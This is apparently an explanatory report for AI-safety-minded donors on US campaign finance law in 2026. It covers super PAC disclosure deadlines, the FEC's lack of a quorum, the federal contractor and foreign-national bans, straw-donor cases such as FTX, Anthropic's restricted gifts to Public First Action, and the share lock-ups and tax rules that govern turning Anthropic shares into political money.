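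The guidance doesn't cover advertisements that a super PAC buys on its own, but it may help some super PACs indirectly. Campaign Legal Center's *Brown, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission, et al. (Lowest Unit Charge)* (2026) warns that super PACs and candidates can now belong to the same joint fundraising committee, and that the committee can run advertisements much like a campaign's own.

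High prices haven't deterred outside groups. By March 2026 they accounted for almost 65% of advertising spending in House races and 61% in Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending*. A super PAC can avoid the largest price gaps by advertising before the discount period begins, or by using mail, online advertisements and canvassers.

Without the campaign's guidance, a super PAC may send voters a message they have already heard, or spend heavily on television when the campaign most needs people to vote early. It may also embarrass the candidate. In the 2026 Republican primary that Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost, a super PAC supporting him used AI-generated images that falsely showed his opponent running away from a battlefield. An AI safety donor who had paid for that advertisement would have found it hard to justify.

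Professional consultants also tend to choose whatever message wins votes, and that message is seldom about AI. In the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, Petry found that super PACs funded by rival AI interests advertised about immigration, health care and other prominent issues, but not AI. That may well have been the best way to influence the result, but when a candidate wins because of immigration advertisements, neither the candidate nor other politicians learn much about whether voters care about AI safety.

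### When voters learn the donor's name

Voters can see from the 24-hour and 48-hour reports how much a super PAC spent and which candidate it supported or opposed, but they have to wait for its regular reports to see who gave the money.

A super PAC may file those reports monthly or quarterly. A monthly filer lists each month's donors by the 20th of the next month. A quarterly filer that is active in a primary must also file a report 12 days before the vote, covering gifts up to the 20th day before it. Monthly filers don't have to file this report, as the FEC's *Switching Filing Frequency?* (2016) explains. Depending on the date of the primary, the choice can substantially affect which gifts are disclosed before the vote.

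| 2026 primary | Monthly filer: gifts stay unpublished until after the vote if made from | Quarterly filer: the same, if made from |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, March 17 | February 1 | February 26 |
| Kentucky, May 19 | April 1 | April 30 |
| New York, June 23 | June 1 | June 4 |

Under the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*, a monthly filer had until May 20 to list its April donors. Kentucky held its primary on May 19, so someone who gave on April 1 could stay unnamed for the last seven weeks of the campaign. In New York, a monthly filer had to list its May donors by three days before the primary, so only those who gave in June could stay unnamed until the vote. Before the general election, both monthly and quarterly filers had to report gifts made through October 14, so only later donors could stay unnamed on election day.

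Groups use these dates deliberately. Three super PACs appeared shortly before the Illinois primaries and named their donors only after the vote. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) found that two of them had received money from the super PAC of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, and that one of those two had passed $1 million to the third. The secrecy was only partly successful, because journalists had already suspected the connection from the groups' shared consultants.

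A super PAC can also miss a deadline and hope to escape punishment. The super PAC that supported Massie spent nearly $6.7 million, and Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Pop-Up PAC Targeting Kentucky Primary Violated Federal Reporting Rules* (2026) alleges that the group failed to file a report due on May 7. If it had chosen the monthly schedule, it apparently could have legally kept its April donors' names private until after the vote.

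Such a delay can stop an opponent from making the donor an issue in the primary, but it doesn't protect a donor who fears for her career, because her name still becomes public a few weeks later. She would do better to make a general gift to a 501(c)(4) group.

The AI industry's super PACs and those that favour regulation have mostly used another method, dividing their operations into Democratic and Republican branches. Voters then hear from a group that seems to belong to their own party. Donors can also support only one party, as investor Ron Conway did by giving to the Democratic branch of the industry's network. This is a practical way for safety donors who agree on little besides AI to work together, though a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center told The Intercept that it misleads voters.

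Democrats introduced a bill in 2026 to stop super PACs from appearing just before an election and naming their donors only after it, according to HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim at One of the Most Deceptive Practices*. Democrats take control of the Senate early in 2027, so the bill may get further than earlier ones, although the president could veto it.

### A commission that cannot vote

The FEC needs four votes for most important decisions, and it has had fewer than four members since May 1, 2025. Congress gave it six seats, with no more than three for either party. Two Republican commissioners resigned between January and April 2025, and President Trump removed a Democrat, who disputes that the president had the power to do so. A third Republican left in October, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

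FEC staff still publish reports, answer questions from committees and accept complaints. But without a quorum, the commission can't open investigations, impose fines, write rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits. Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*, called this the longest such gap in the agency's history. Unless it gets new members, the FEC may also be unable to defend its own opinion in the lawsuit over canvassing.

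Campaign finance law remains in force. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025), a report for Congress, explains that a restored commission can punish violations from the gap, and that the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. The commission generally has five years to act, so a super PAC that broke the rules in May 2026 could face a penalty until May 2031. Some offenders will probably escape, because by December 2026 more than 300 cases were waiting and nearly a third were close to the five-year limit.

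The gap may end soon. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but the Senate did little about them until after the midterm elections. In November, former Republican commissioners warned the Senate's leader that Democrats could block the two "indefinitely" if the Senate did not act (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). The Rules Committee approved both on December 1 in a party-line vote. The full Senate will probably confirm them before the Republicans lose their majority, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

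If it does, the commission will have only four members, and all four will have to agree before it can fine anyone or answer a question. The FEC would lose its quorum again if one of them left. Broussard's term ended in 2023 and Lindenbaum's ends in April 2027, though both may stay until the Senate confirms successors.

The Federal Election Commission's lack of a quorum hasn't made lawful spending faster, because no step between the donor's decision and the advertisement needs a commission vote. It has made breaking the rules less risky, at least for now, which mainly helps people willing to miss a report or hide who they are paying. Safety donors would be unwise to do either, because they have rich opponents who would gladly file a complaint, and a new commission would have several years to act on it.

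The lack of new advisory opinions affects long-term planning more than urgent decisions. Texas Majority PAC waited almost ten weeks for its opinion in 2024, when the commission could still vote, so a donor with three weeks to act could not have expected one in time. But suppose a group wants to know before the 2028 primaries whether a donor who helped write a candidate's AI platform may also approve a super PAC's scripts. If the commission had been able to vote, the group could have asked in 2025 or 2026 and had an answer by now. If the Senate confirms the two nominees, the group should ask early in 2027, while the commission still has four members.

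## Contractors, foreign nationals and straw donors

A super PAC can accept contributions of any size from an American billionaire, but none from a company with a federal contract or a foreigner without a green card. These bans affect some of the most important safety donors. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, and many researchers at AI companies live in the United States on work visas. They can't avoid the bans by giving through someone else, because it is a crime to make a political contribution in another person's name.

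### The contractor ban

The ban on political contributions by federal contractors dates from 1940. Lincoln's *The Case for Requiring Federal Contractors to Disclose Their Secret Political Contributions* quotes the bill's sponsor, who considered money from people who profited from government contracts the greatest source of corruption in American politics. Under the U.S. Code's *Contributions by Government contractors*, a contractor may not contribute, directly or indirectly, to a party, committee or candidate, "or to any person for any political purpose or use". The law also bars anyone from knowingly asking a contractor for such a contribution.

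The ban begins when an agency asks for bids or starts negotiating, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work or the negotiations end, whichever comes later, so it also covers losing bidders for a while. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* confirms that contractors may not give to super PACs or pay for their own advertisements urging people to vote for a federal candidate. State and local elections are exempt, so a company with a Pentagon contract could give to a candidate for governor of California if the state's rules allow it.

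People who personally contract with the government face tighter limits on giving than the employees of a large contractor. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*, they may not give even from their private savings, although their spouses may. A safety researcher who advises a federal agency as an independent consultant can't give $3,500 to a House candidate until her contract ends, but she could if a consulting firm employed her to give the same advice.

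A large company, unlike a consultant, can make political gifts while a separate subsidiary holds its federal contracts, provided the parent company has enough money from other sources to pay for them. In 2014 the FEC voted five to one to dismiss a complaint about a gift from Chevron to a Republican super PAC, because a separate subsidiary held the contracts. Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case, FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor Ban* (2014) describes this as the agency's long-standing practice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) that the distinction "essentially guts the law". He has a point, because an official who awards a contract to the subsidiary will know who owns it.

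Companies that break the ban usually pay a modest fine. Suffolk Construction paid $34,000 in 2017 for giving $200,000 to a Democratic super PAC, and the Hamilton Company paid $56,000 for giving $300,000 in the 2020 elections. Both fines were less than a fifth of the gift. Marathon, an oil company with few federal contracts, paid $85,000, according to Mondaq's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions*. A company that knowingly breaks the ban also risks prosecution, and the publicity could harm it more than any fine.

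Marathon also argued that the Constitution doesn't allow the ban to cover super PACs. If independent spending can't corrupt, as *Citizens United* held, it is hard to see why a contractor's gift to a group that only spends independently would. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the contractor ban in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), citing a long history of contracts traded for campaign money. But Pillsbury's *DC Circuit Upholds 44 Year Old Ban* notes that the case concerned individuals who wanted to give to candidates and parties, and the court did not rule on companies or super PACs. A contractor might eventually win with Marathon's argument, but not in the few weeks before a primary.

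### Anthropic's $40 million

The contractor ban came up before Anthropic had given anything. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that senior employees were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and that executives would probably give to a new network led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed out that Carson's plan combined super PACs with a 501(c)(4) group, which could take money from a contractor without naming the contractor and then fund the super PACs. Neither Carson nor the group's spokesperson would promise to refuse money from Anthropic.

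On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to that group, Public First Action. The company wrote that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It didn't mention any limit on election spending. Most journalists assumed the gift was campaign money. Bloomberg Government published *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) the same day. A week later, its *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a PAC "backed by Anthropic" was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores.

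Anthropic disclosed that it had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections" only after Transformer asked in April whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. Transformer had assumed, like everyone else, that the gift was funding Public First Action's election work. It thought the confusion had probably helped the group, because politicians and other donors believed that a very rich company was funding that work and might soon fund much more of it.

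Public First Action had collected more than $80 million by June 30, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so about $60 million had come from other donors. Carson told CNBC that these included employees of OpenAI and Google (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

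On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which brought its total to $40 million, and this time it published the restriction. Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. That is stricter than the contractor ban, which doesn't apply to state and local elections, and broader than the company's April statement, in which it mentioned only federal elections.

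The earlier impression has lasted anyway. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) named Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that had given more than $180 million to political groups in "an open effort to elect candidates". The published terms of Anthropic's corporate gifts do not fit that description well, though critics have reasons to distrust the distinction.

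### Can a contractor give to a 501(c)(4) group?

Critics argue that a 501(c)(4) group lets a contractor do indirectly what the law forbids. According to Lincoln, the FEC has punished contractors for giving to super PACs but has not applied the ban to gifts to politically active non-profits, even though some of these groups pass money to super PACs. He suggests two explanations: the agency rarely learns about such gifts, and it might reason that a group that can't legally be mainly political can't receive a political contribution.

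The wording of the statute supports the critics when a gift has no restrictions. A 501(c)(4) group is a "person" in law, and a contractor that makes an unrestricted gift to one that openly backs candidates has reason to expect that the money could go to elections. A written restriction answers most of that argument. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would break the law by earmarking a gift for the group's super PAC. Anthropic's terms instead bar the group from using its gift that way.

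The restricted money can still help the group's election work. Public First Action can use Anthropic's $40 million for research and policy advertising and save its other donors' money for campaigns. The $40 million also counts as ordinary spending under the primary-activity test. That would let the group spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections if the limit is half of its budget, or about $27 million if the limit is 40%. The contractor ban doesn't prevent this, because it restricts what a contractor gives, not election spending funded by other donors.

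The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. A federal judge later found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Even if Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, the ban would still apply as long as the company had a contract, or was negotiating one, with any federal agency.

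### What a contractor's staff may do

The contractor ban does not apply to a company's employees, executives or shareholders when they spend their own money. By October 2026, Transformer's tracker of political gifts had recorded $5.29 million from Anthropic's staff, of which about $4.1 million went to super PACs. One machine learning researcher had given $790,000 to a single super PAC. These sums are much smaller than the company's $40 million, but unlike the company's money, they can fund express advocacy.

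The gifts must really be personal. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), by a lawyer who advises contractors, warns that if the company reimburses the gifts, or even has its staff help make them, they can become illegal gifts from the company. An Anthropic engineer may give most of a large salary to a super PAC, but Anthropic may not offer her a bonus for doing so. The ban also does not apply to AnthroPAC, because its contributions come from employees.

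### Foreign nationals

The ban on foreign money covers state and local elections as well as federal ones. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) explains that foreign citizens may not give to a candidate, party or political committee, pay for express advocacy, or fund electioneering communications. Dual US citizens and green card holders are exempt, but Covington's *Compliance with Ban on Contributions from Foreign Nationals* (2016) points out that the ban applies to people on work visas, however long they have lived in the country. A researcher who has spent eight years in San Francisco on work visas and owns $50 million of shares in an AI company can't give $25 to a local school board candidate.

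The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids foreign nationals to "directly or indirectly participate" in an organisation's decisions about election spending. Barry Zekelman is a Canadian who owns a steel company in the United States, and one of its subsidiaries gave $1.75 million to a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. The money was American, and the defence was that a US citizen had made the final decision. LexBlog reports that the FEC rejected that argument because Zekelman had taken part in the discussion. The case settled for $975,000.

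In an older case, four foreign directors and one American voted to give $50,000 to a committee that would make political contributions, and put the American in sole charge of it. The FEC decided that the vote itself made the committee's later contributions illegal. A safety group with British or Canadian board members should therefore keep them out of both votes on its election budget and decisions about which candidates to support.

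The rule on foreign nationals is awkward for AI safety, whose donors and advisers often live in different countries. It covers the decisions of "any person", but its examples are all organisations, so it is less clear whether a grant adviser in London may tell an individual American donor which House candidates to support. It is safer for the adviser to analyse the policies and leave the choice of candidates to American colleagues.

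Fundraising inside an AI company is also risky because it is illegal to ask a foreign national for a contribution. Covington noted that the FEC had never said whether a disclaimer would protect someone who made the request in a meeting where foreign nationals were present. An engineer who asks for donations to a candidate in a company-wide chat would take the same risk. If a campaign suspects that a gift is foreign, it has ten days to return or deposit it. If it deposits the gift, it has 30 days from receipt to confirm that the gift is legal, which it can do immediately with a copy of the donor's US passport. The campaign can't safely spend the money until then, and the delay might last through the final weeks of a primary.

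Foreign nationals may still volunteer for a campaign if nobody pays them. The FEC has allowed these volunteers to design graphics and websites, speak at events and ask Americans for contributions. They may not manage the campaign or take part in its decisions.

Foreign nationals may also spend unlimited sums on policy. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa challenged the ban on foreign nationals' election spending and lost, but the court stressed that foreigners may still spend money advocating their views on issues. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion. Jaan Tallinn may therefore fund research, public education or a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying against a federal override of state AI laws. Unless he has a green card or US citizenship, he should state in writing that the group may not use his money for elections, much as Anthropic did.

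A US group that lobbies at the request of a donor abroad may have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, so the donor is safer letting the group choose its own work. Federal election law generally lets foreigners pay for campaigns on ballot measures, but some states, including Ohio, have banned this.

### FTX and the price of a borrowed name

A straw donor is someone who gives another person's money under his own name. Federal law prohibits giving through a straw donor, acting as one, and knowingly accepting such a gift. In *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), an appeals court held that the law covers someone who repays straw donors afterwards as well as someone who gives them the money first. A person who knowingly and wilfully gives $25,000 or more in a year through straw donors can go to prison for up to five years.

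The best-known case is that of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was briefly one of the largest funders of AI safety and who founded FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Besides giving tens of millions of dollars openly, he arranged for two of his executives to make political donations with money from his trading firm, Alameda Research. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave mainly to Democrats, and Ryan Salame, who helped run its business in the Bahamas, gave mainly to Republicans. Prosecutors argued that this let Bankman-Fried evade contribution limits and buy influence in both parties without attaching his name to every cause.

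A February 2023 indictment of Bankman-Fried alleged more than 300 illegal contributions. A second indictment that August alleged that he had used stolen customer deposits to make more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 elections.

| Person | Gifts in his own name | Convictions | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | About $40 million in the 2022 elections | Seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, after a trial | 25 years in prison and forfeiture of $11 billion |
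| Ryan Salame | About $24 million | Conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions, and conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, after a guilty plea | Seven and a half years in prison, more than $6 million in forfeiture and more than $5 million in restitution |
| Nishad Singh | More than $8 million | Six counts, including fraud and a campaign finance conspiracy, after a guilty plea | Time served and three years of supervised release |

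No jury convicted Bankman-Fried of a campaign finance crime. Prosecutors dropped that charge in July 2023 because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it, though they still used the contributions as evidence of how he had used customers' money. Salame's sentence is the best guide to how seriously a judge may take straw giving. It was longer than the five to seven years prosecutors had requested, but it also punished him for the unlicensed business. Singh avoided further punishment largely because he had helped the prosecution.

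Alameda recorded its transfers to Salame as loans, but that didn't protect him. A safety donor who "lent" ten friends $7,000 each so they could donate to a House candidate would be committing the same crime on a smaller scale. Anthropic employees who donate their pay are in a different position, because they earned the money and may keep it.

### Swapping a campaign gift for a charitable one

Suppose a British researcher on a work visa wants to give $3,500 to a House candidate, and her American colleague plans to give $3,500 to a malaria charity. They agree to trade, so he gives to the candidate and she gives to the charity. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether this would be legal for someone who isn't a US citizen. Two readers thought not, but neither claimed to be a lawyer, and no court or FEC ruling seems to address a trade like this between individuals.

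The swap is arguably legal. The American spends his own money, under his own name, on a candidate he may legally support. His colleague's $3,500 never reaches him or the campaign. The FEC has also allowed companies to match their employees' gifts to the company PAC with donations to charity, as long as the employees get no tangible benefit in return. Companies can't give to federal candidates either, yet the FEC did not treat the matching donations as illegal contributions.

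But the foreign-national ban covers gifts made "directly or indirectly", and this one looks indirect. The American would otherwise have given $3,500 to the charity. After the swap, the charity still gets $3,500 and the candidate gets $3,500 too, but the American has spent no more than he planned because the British researcher supplied the extra money. The result is the same as if she had handed him $3,500 in cash for the candidate, which would plainly be a crime.

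The law expressly lets a company pay the costs of raising money for its PAC but gives foreign nationals no similar right, so the matching schemes don't show that the swap is legal. The American could also be liable, because FEC rules forbid anyone to give "substantial assistance" to a foreign contribution. People who agree to trade votes have more protection. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), an appeals court held that the Constitution protected websites that matched voters who wanted to trade votes, but it distinguished those trades from deals that exchange votes for money.

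Other people might want a swap for different reasons, and some have a better case.

| Who gives to the charity | Why she doesn't give to the candidate herself | Is the swap legal? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher on a work visa | The foreign-national ban | Almost certainly not |
| A consultant with a federal contract | The contractor ban, which also covers indirect gifts | Almost certainly not |
| An American who has already given the maximum | The cap on contributions | Probably not |
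| A donor whose money is all in a DAF | Charitable money may not support a candidate | Probably not |
| An American who wants to keep her name off the record | She could, but her name would become public | Doubtful |

The last person has the strongest defence, because she could lawfully have made the gift herself. But if a court decided that she was the gift's real source, the public record would show the wrong name, which the straw-donor law is meant to prevent. The DAF donor would also be using a charity's money to obtain a campaign contribution, which could get both her and the fund's sponsor into trouble. She could lawfully make her planned research grants from the DAF instead, and give the cash this frees to politics.

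The British researcher can't promise anyone a donation in return for giving to a candidate, but she can get much of what she wants without such a deal. She may tell American friends why she thinks a candidate deserves support and, as an unpaid volunteer, ask them to give. She may also decide on her own to give more to charities that she expects American donors to neglect in an election year.

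## Turning company shares into political money

A donor who is an American citizen with no government contract may still have nothing to give, because her fortune is in shares she can't yet sell. Most people who grew rich at Anthropic were in this position until the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. They can now sell some of their shares, but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell the rest, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027.

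### What the donors own

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the initial public offering (IPO) price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion, and all seven were worth about $140 billion. Three weeks earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued all seven stakes at $99 billion, using the price from the last private funding round.

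Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold a combined $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The earliest employees surely own far more than last year's recruits. It is unclear how much of the total belongs to safety donors, since some employees will give to global health or animal welfare and many will keep their money.

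Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have an older fortune, mostly from Facebook. Transformer's March 2026 comparison implies that Moskovitz was then worth about $10 billion. Facebook's parent company has been publicly traded since 2012, so no lock-up stops him from selling those shares. The assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, are charitable, so they can never pay for election work.

The couple also invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the *New York Times* the couple had moved this stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. They haven't named the non-profit. Some of the stake could support candidates if the non-profit is a 501(c)(4) group, but if it is a charity, the stake is as unavailable for elections as the rest of Good Ventures' money.

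| Holder | Estimated value | Date of estimate | Could it pay for election work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $140 billion | November 18, 2026 | Yes, but they have pledged 80% to philanthropy |
| Anthropic's employees | $232 billion | November 19, 2026 | Yes, except what they have pledged to charities |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $10 billion | March 2026 | Yes, if he owns it personally |
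| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | November 23, 2026 | Almost certainly not |

The last row shows a fund that Anthropic owns and has given 846.8 million shares. Employees don't control it, and a federal contractor could hardly use it for federal elections.

Other safety donors have smaller or less useful holdings. Jaan Tallinn is a foreign national, so he can spend the proceeds of his Anthropic shares on lobbying but not on elections. Google's shares have traded publicly for more than twenty years, so its safety-minded employees can sell theirs whenever the company's employee trading rules allow. One donation adviser's quick guess is that Anthropic shares make up well over half of the wealth held by people who give mainly to protect humanity's long-term future. The figures above make that plausible.

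### The sale of early 2026

Before the listing, Anthropic's contracts generally barred staff and investors from selling their shares without the company's permission. The contracts also barred them from borrowing against the shares, which rich people often do to raise cash without selling.

Anthropic let current and former employees sell shares once in 2026. In February, less than two weeks after a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, it allowed them to sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors. Each person could sell up to $10 million before tax, and together they sold about $5 billion. Their donor-advised funds sold another $250 million. Employees wanted the funds to sell more, but the rules for the sale capped the total.

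Each seller could sell at most $10 million in shares, so at least 500 people must have taken part to reach $5 billion. Someone who sold the full amount could have kept about $6.3 million after tax. Transformer's tracker recorded $5.29 million in political gifts that Anthropic's staff had made by October, about 0.1% of what they had raised in the sale. A shortage of cash therefore can't be the main reason staff gave so little to politics in 2026, although some sellers were probably foreign nationals or had no interest in giving.

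### When insiders can sell

Most of the cash raised in the IPO went to Anthropic, which sold nearly all of the 1.127 billion shares that investors bought at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Some existing shareholders also sold shares, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had said they would. They included the founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

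That was only about 1.4% of each founder's stake, yet it may be the largest sum of cash held by anyone sympathetic to AI safety. If a founder pays the top federal and California tax rates on all of it, about $176 million remains. Public First Action, which has the best-funded political operation on the AI safety side, had raised a little over $80 million by the end of June. Any one of the seven founders could double that total and have money left over.

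A lock-up restricts sales of the remaining shares. Shareholders agree to it with the company and the banks that manage the IPO, which want to avoid a rush of selling in the first weeks. The terms are in the prospectus, which describes the offering to investors. Safety donors had expected Anthropic to block sales of nearly all shares for six months, but staff got looser terms.

Directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the IPO price, five times what staff had sold in February. The limit was 10% of the group's locked-up shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the 10% limit applied to each person individually,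 an employee with $10 million of shares could sell $1 million immediately.

| Date | Shares that holders may begin to sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million held by staff and directors other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million more under lock-up |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million more |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
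| Two trading days after Anthropic reports its 2026 results | About 1.7 billion more |
| May 17, 2027, at the latest | Everything that most holders still have under lock-up, and part of the founders' shares |
| November 18, 2027, at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

The last two dates are 180 and 365 days after the prospectus. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that both could come sooner, because the first lock-up may end after the company reports its first-quarter 2027 results and the founders' lock-up may end after it reports its third-quarter results.

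The releases in December, January and February probably help investors more than staff. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring, and they can't give them away either. They therefore can't help a 501(c)(4) group fight a bill in January by donating locked-up shares for it to sell. Donor-advised funds that already own Anthropic shares probably have the same terms as most holders, so they may not be able to sell everything until May, which would delay their research grants and support for charities that lobby.

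The lock-up matters more for spending on bills than for spending on elections. Even the founders will be free to sell by November 2027, before the first congressional primaries of 2028, but Congress may well vote on overriding state AI laws in the first months of 2027.

### After the lock-up

Once the lock-up ends, a donor who sells shares receives the money on the next business day and can wire it to a super PAC that afternoon. A $10 million sale won't move the share price, since it amounts to about 120,000 shares at the IPO price and investors traded 857 million on the first day.

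Insider-trading law is a bigger obstacle. Employees may not sell shares while they know important facts that the company hasn't published, and most listed companies ban staff from trading in the weeks before they report results. An Anthropic researcher may know for months that an unreleased model is much better than anything on the market. Even if she were quite sure that this called for urgent new laws, knowing about the model would bar her from selling shares to campaign for them.

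Preset trading plans solve part of this problem. An employee who has no inside information tells a broker to sell a set number of shares on set dates, and the sales go ahead whatever she learns later. *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says Anthropic considered making all rank-and-file employees sell this way.

Federal rules require most employees to wait at least 30 days between adopting a trading plan and the first sale under it. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days. An employee who can sell only through a plan, and who hasn't adopted one by three weeks before a vote, can't sell shares in time. An employee whose existing plan sells shares every month will have cash available, as long as she hasn't already spent or promised it.

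A donor who can't sell in time might borrow against her shares after the lock-up ends, if Anthropic and her bank allow it. She would owe no tax on the loan, but the bank would lend only part of the shares' value and could force her to sell if the price fell. She might also persuade another donor with cash to give now if she agrees to support his causes later.

### The match and the pledges

Much of the staff's giving is already unavailable for politics because Anthropic gives employees a strong incentive to donate to charity. The company matches the shares that employees pledge to 501(c)(3) charities, adding three shares for each one from longer-serving employees and one for each one from newer employees. If a longer-serving employee donates $1 million of shares, her chosen charities receive $4 million of shares in total.

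Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the match. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which have almost no voting rights but generally turn into ordinary shares when the owner sells them to an outsider. Other shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares dilute theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for the programme.

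These pledges are legally binding even before the employee transfers the shares. One employee who pledged half of their equity now suspects this was the wrong choice because "the value of political giving may outweigh the tax advantages and donation match".

The regret makes sense only if the other half of the employee's shares isn't enough for politics. The match covers at most half of an employee's shares, so anyone who has pledged the maximum still owns as many shares as they pledged. The employee expects to donate most of the remaining half too, and could spend all of it on elections. If both estimates are about right, the staff as a whole have pledged only about a tenth of their shares. But the people who pledged the most probably care most about giving, and they are also the most likely to want to spend heavily on politics.

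The founders have kept more freedom, because their 80% pledges aren't legally binding. A founder who decided that elections mattered more could drop her pledge without breaking any contract, though she would get very bad press. Even if all seven keep their pledges, they will still have the remaining fifth, which was worth $28 billion at the IPO price.

The founders don't need to keep most of their shares to control the company, either. A separate company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Sataua explains that a founder can stay in that company while keeping as little as 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the IPO.

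### Ten million dollars of shares

Suppose an early employee in California has $10 million of Anthropic shares that she is free to sell. She is in the top tax bracket and has owned the shares for more than a year. She paid almost nothing for them, so nearly all of the $10 million is profit, or capital gain. She could give the shares to a donor-advised fund, give them to a 501(c)(4) group, or sell them and give the cash to a super PAC.

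If she sells, she pays tax at three rates:

- 20% in federal tax on long-term gains
- 3.8% in a federal surtax on investment income
- 13.3% to California, which taxes gains like any other income

Together they come to 37.1%, or $3.71 million. The super PAC receives $6.29 million and can spend it all on elections.

She can't avoid the tax by giving the shares directly to the super PAC. Under section 84 of the tax code, a person who gives a political organisation something that has risen in value owes tax as if she had sold it at its market price. The rule also covers gifts to candidates, parties and traditional PACs. If the super PAC took the shares, it would have the full $10 million, but she would have to pay the $3.71 million in tax from other money.

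A donor-advised fund can sell the shares without paying any tax, so it has $10 million to grant, but it can't spend any of that on elections. Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*, finds it "bizarre" that the donor can also deduct the full value of the shares, including a gain she has never paid tax on. The deduction saves her up to about $3.4 million in federal tax, plus some state tax. But she can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of her income each year, so she needs about $33 million of income, spread over up to six years, to use the whole deduction.

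If she gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) group, she gets no deduction, but she also owes no tax on the gain, because section 84 doesn't apply to gifts to these groups. The group takes over her original cost for tax purposes. If it sells the shares and uses the money only for lobbying and issue advocacy, it normally pays no tax on the gain either, so it can spend the full $10 million. She would have had to sell almost $16 million of shares to give it that much in cash.

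If the group spends money on elections in the year it sells her shares, it owes tax under section 527(f). The tax is 21% of the lesser of its investment income and its election spending, and the gain on the shares counts as investment income. If it spends $4 million on a primary that year, it owes $840,000. The most it could spend on elections from her gift that year is $8.26 million, on which the tax would be $1.74 million. Even on the most generous reading of the primary-activity test, it would also need more than $8.26 million of ordinary spending to keep election work under half of its total spending.

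| Route | Tax on the gain | Money that arrives | Most that can go to elections | What the gift costs her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | None | $10 million | Nothing | About $2.9 million |
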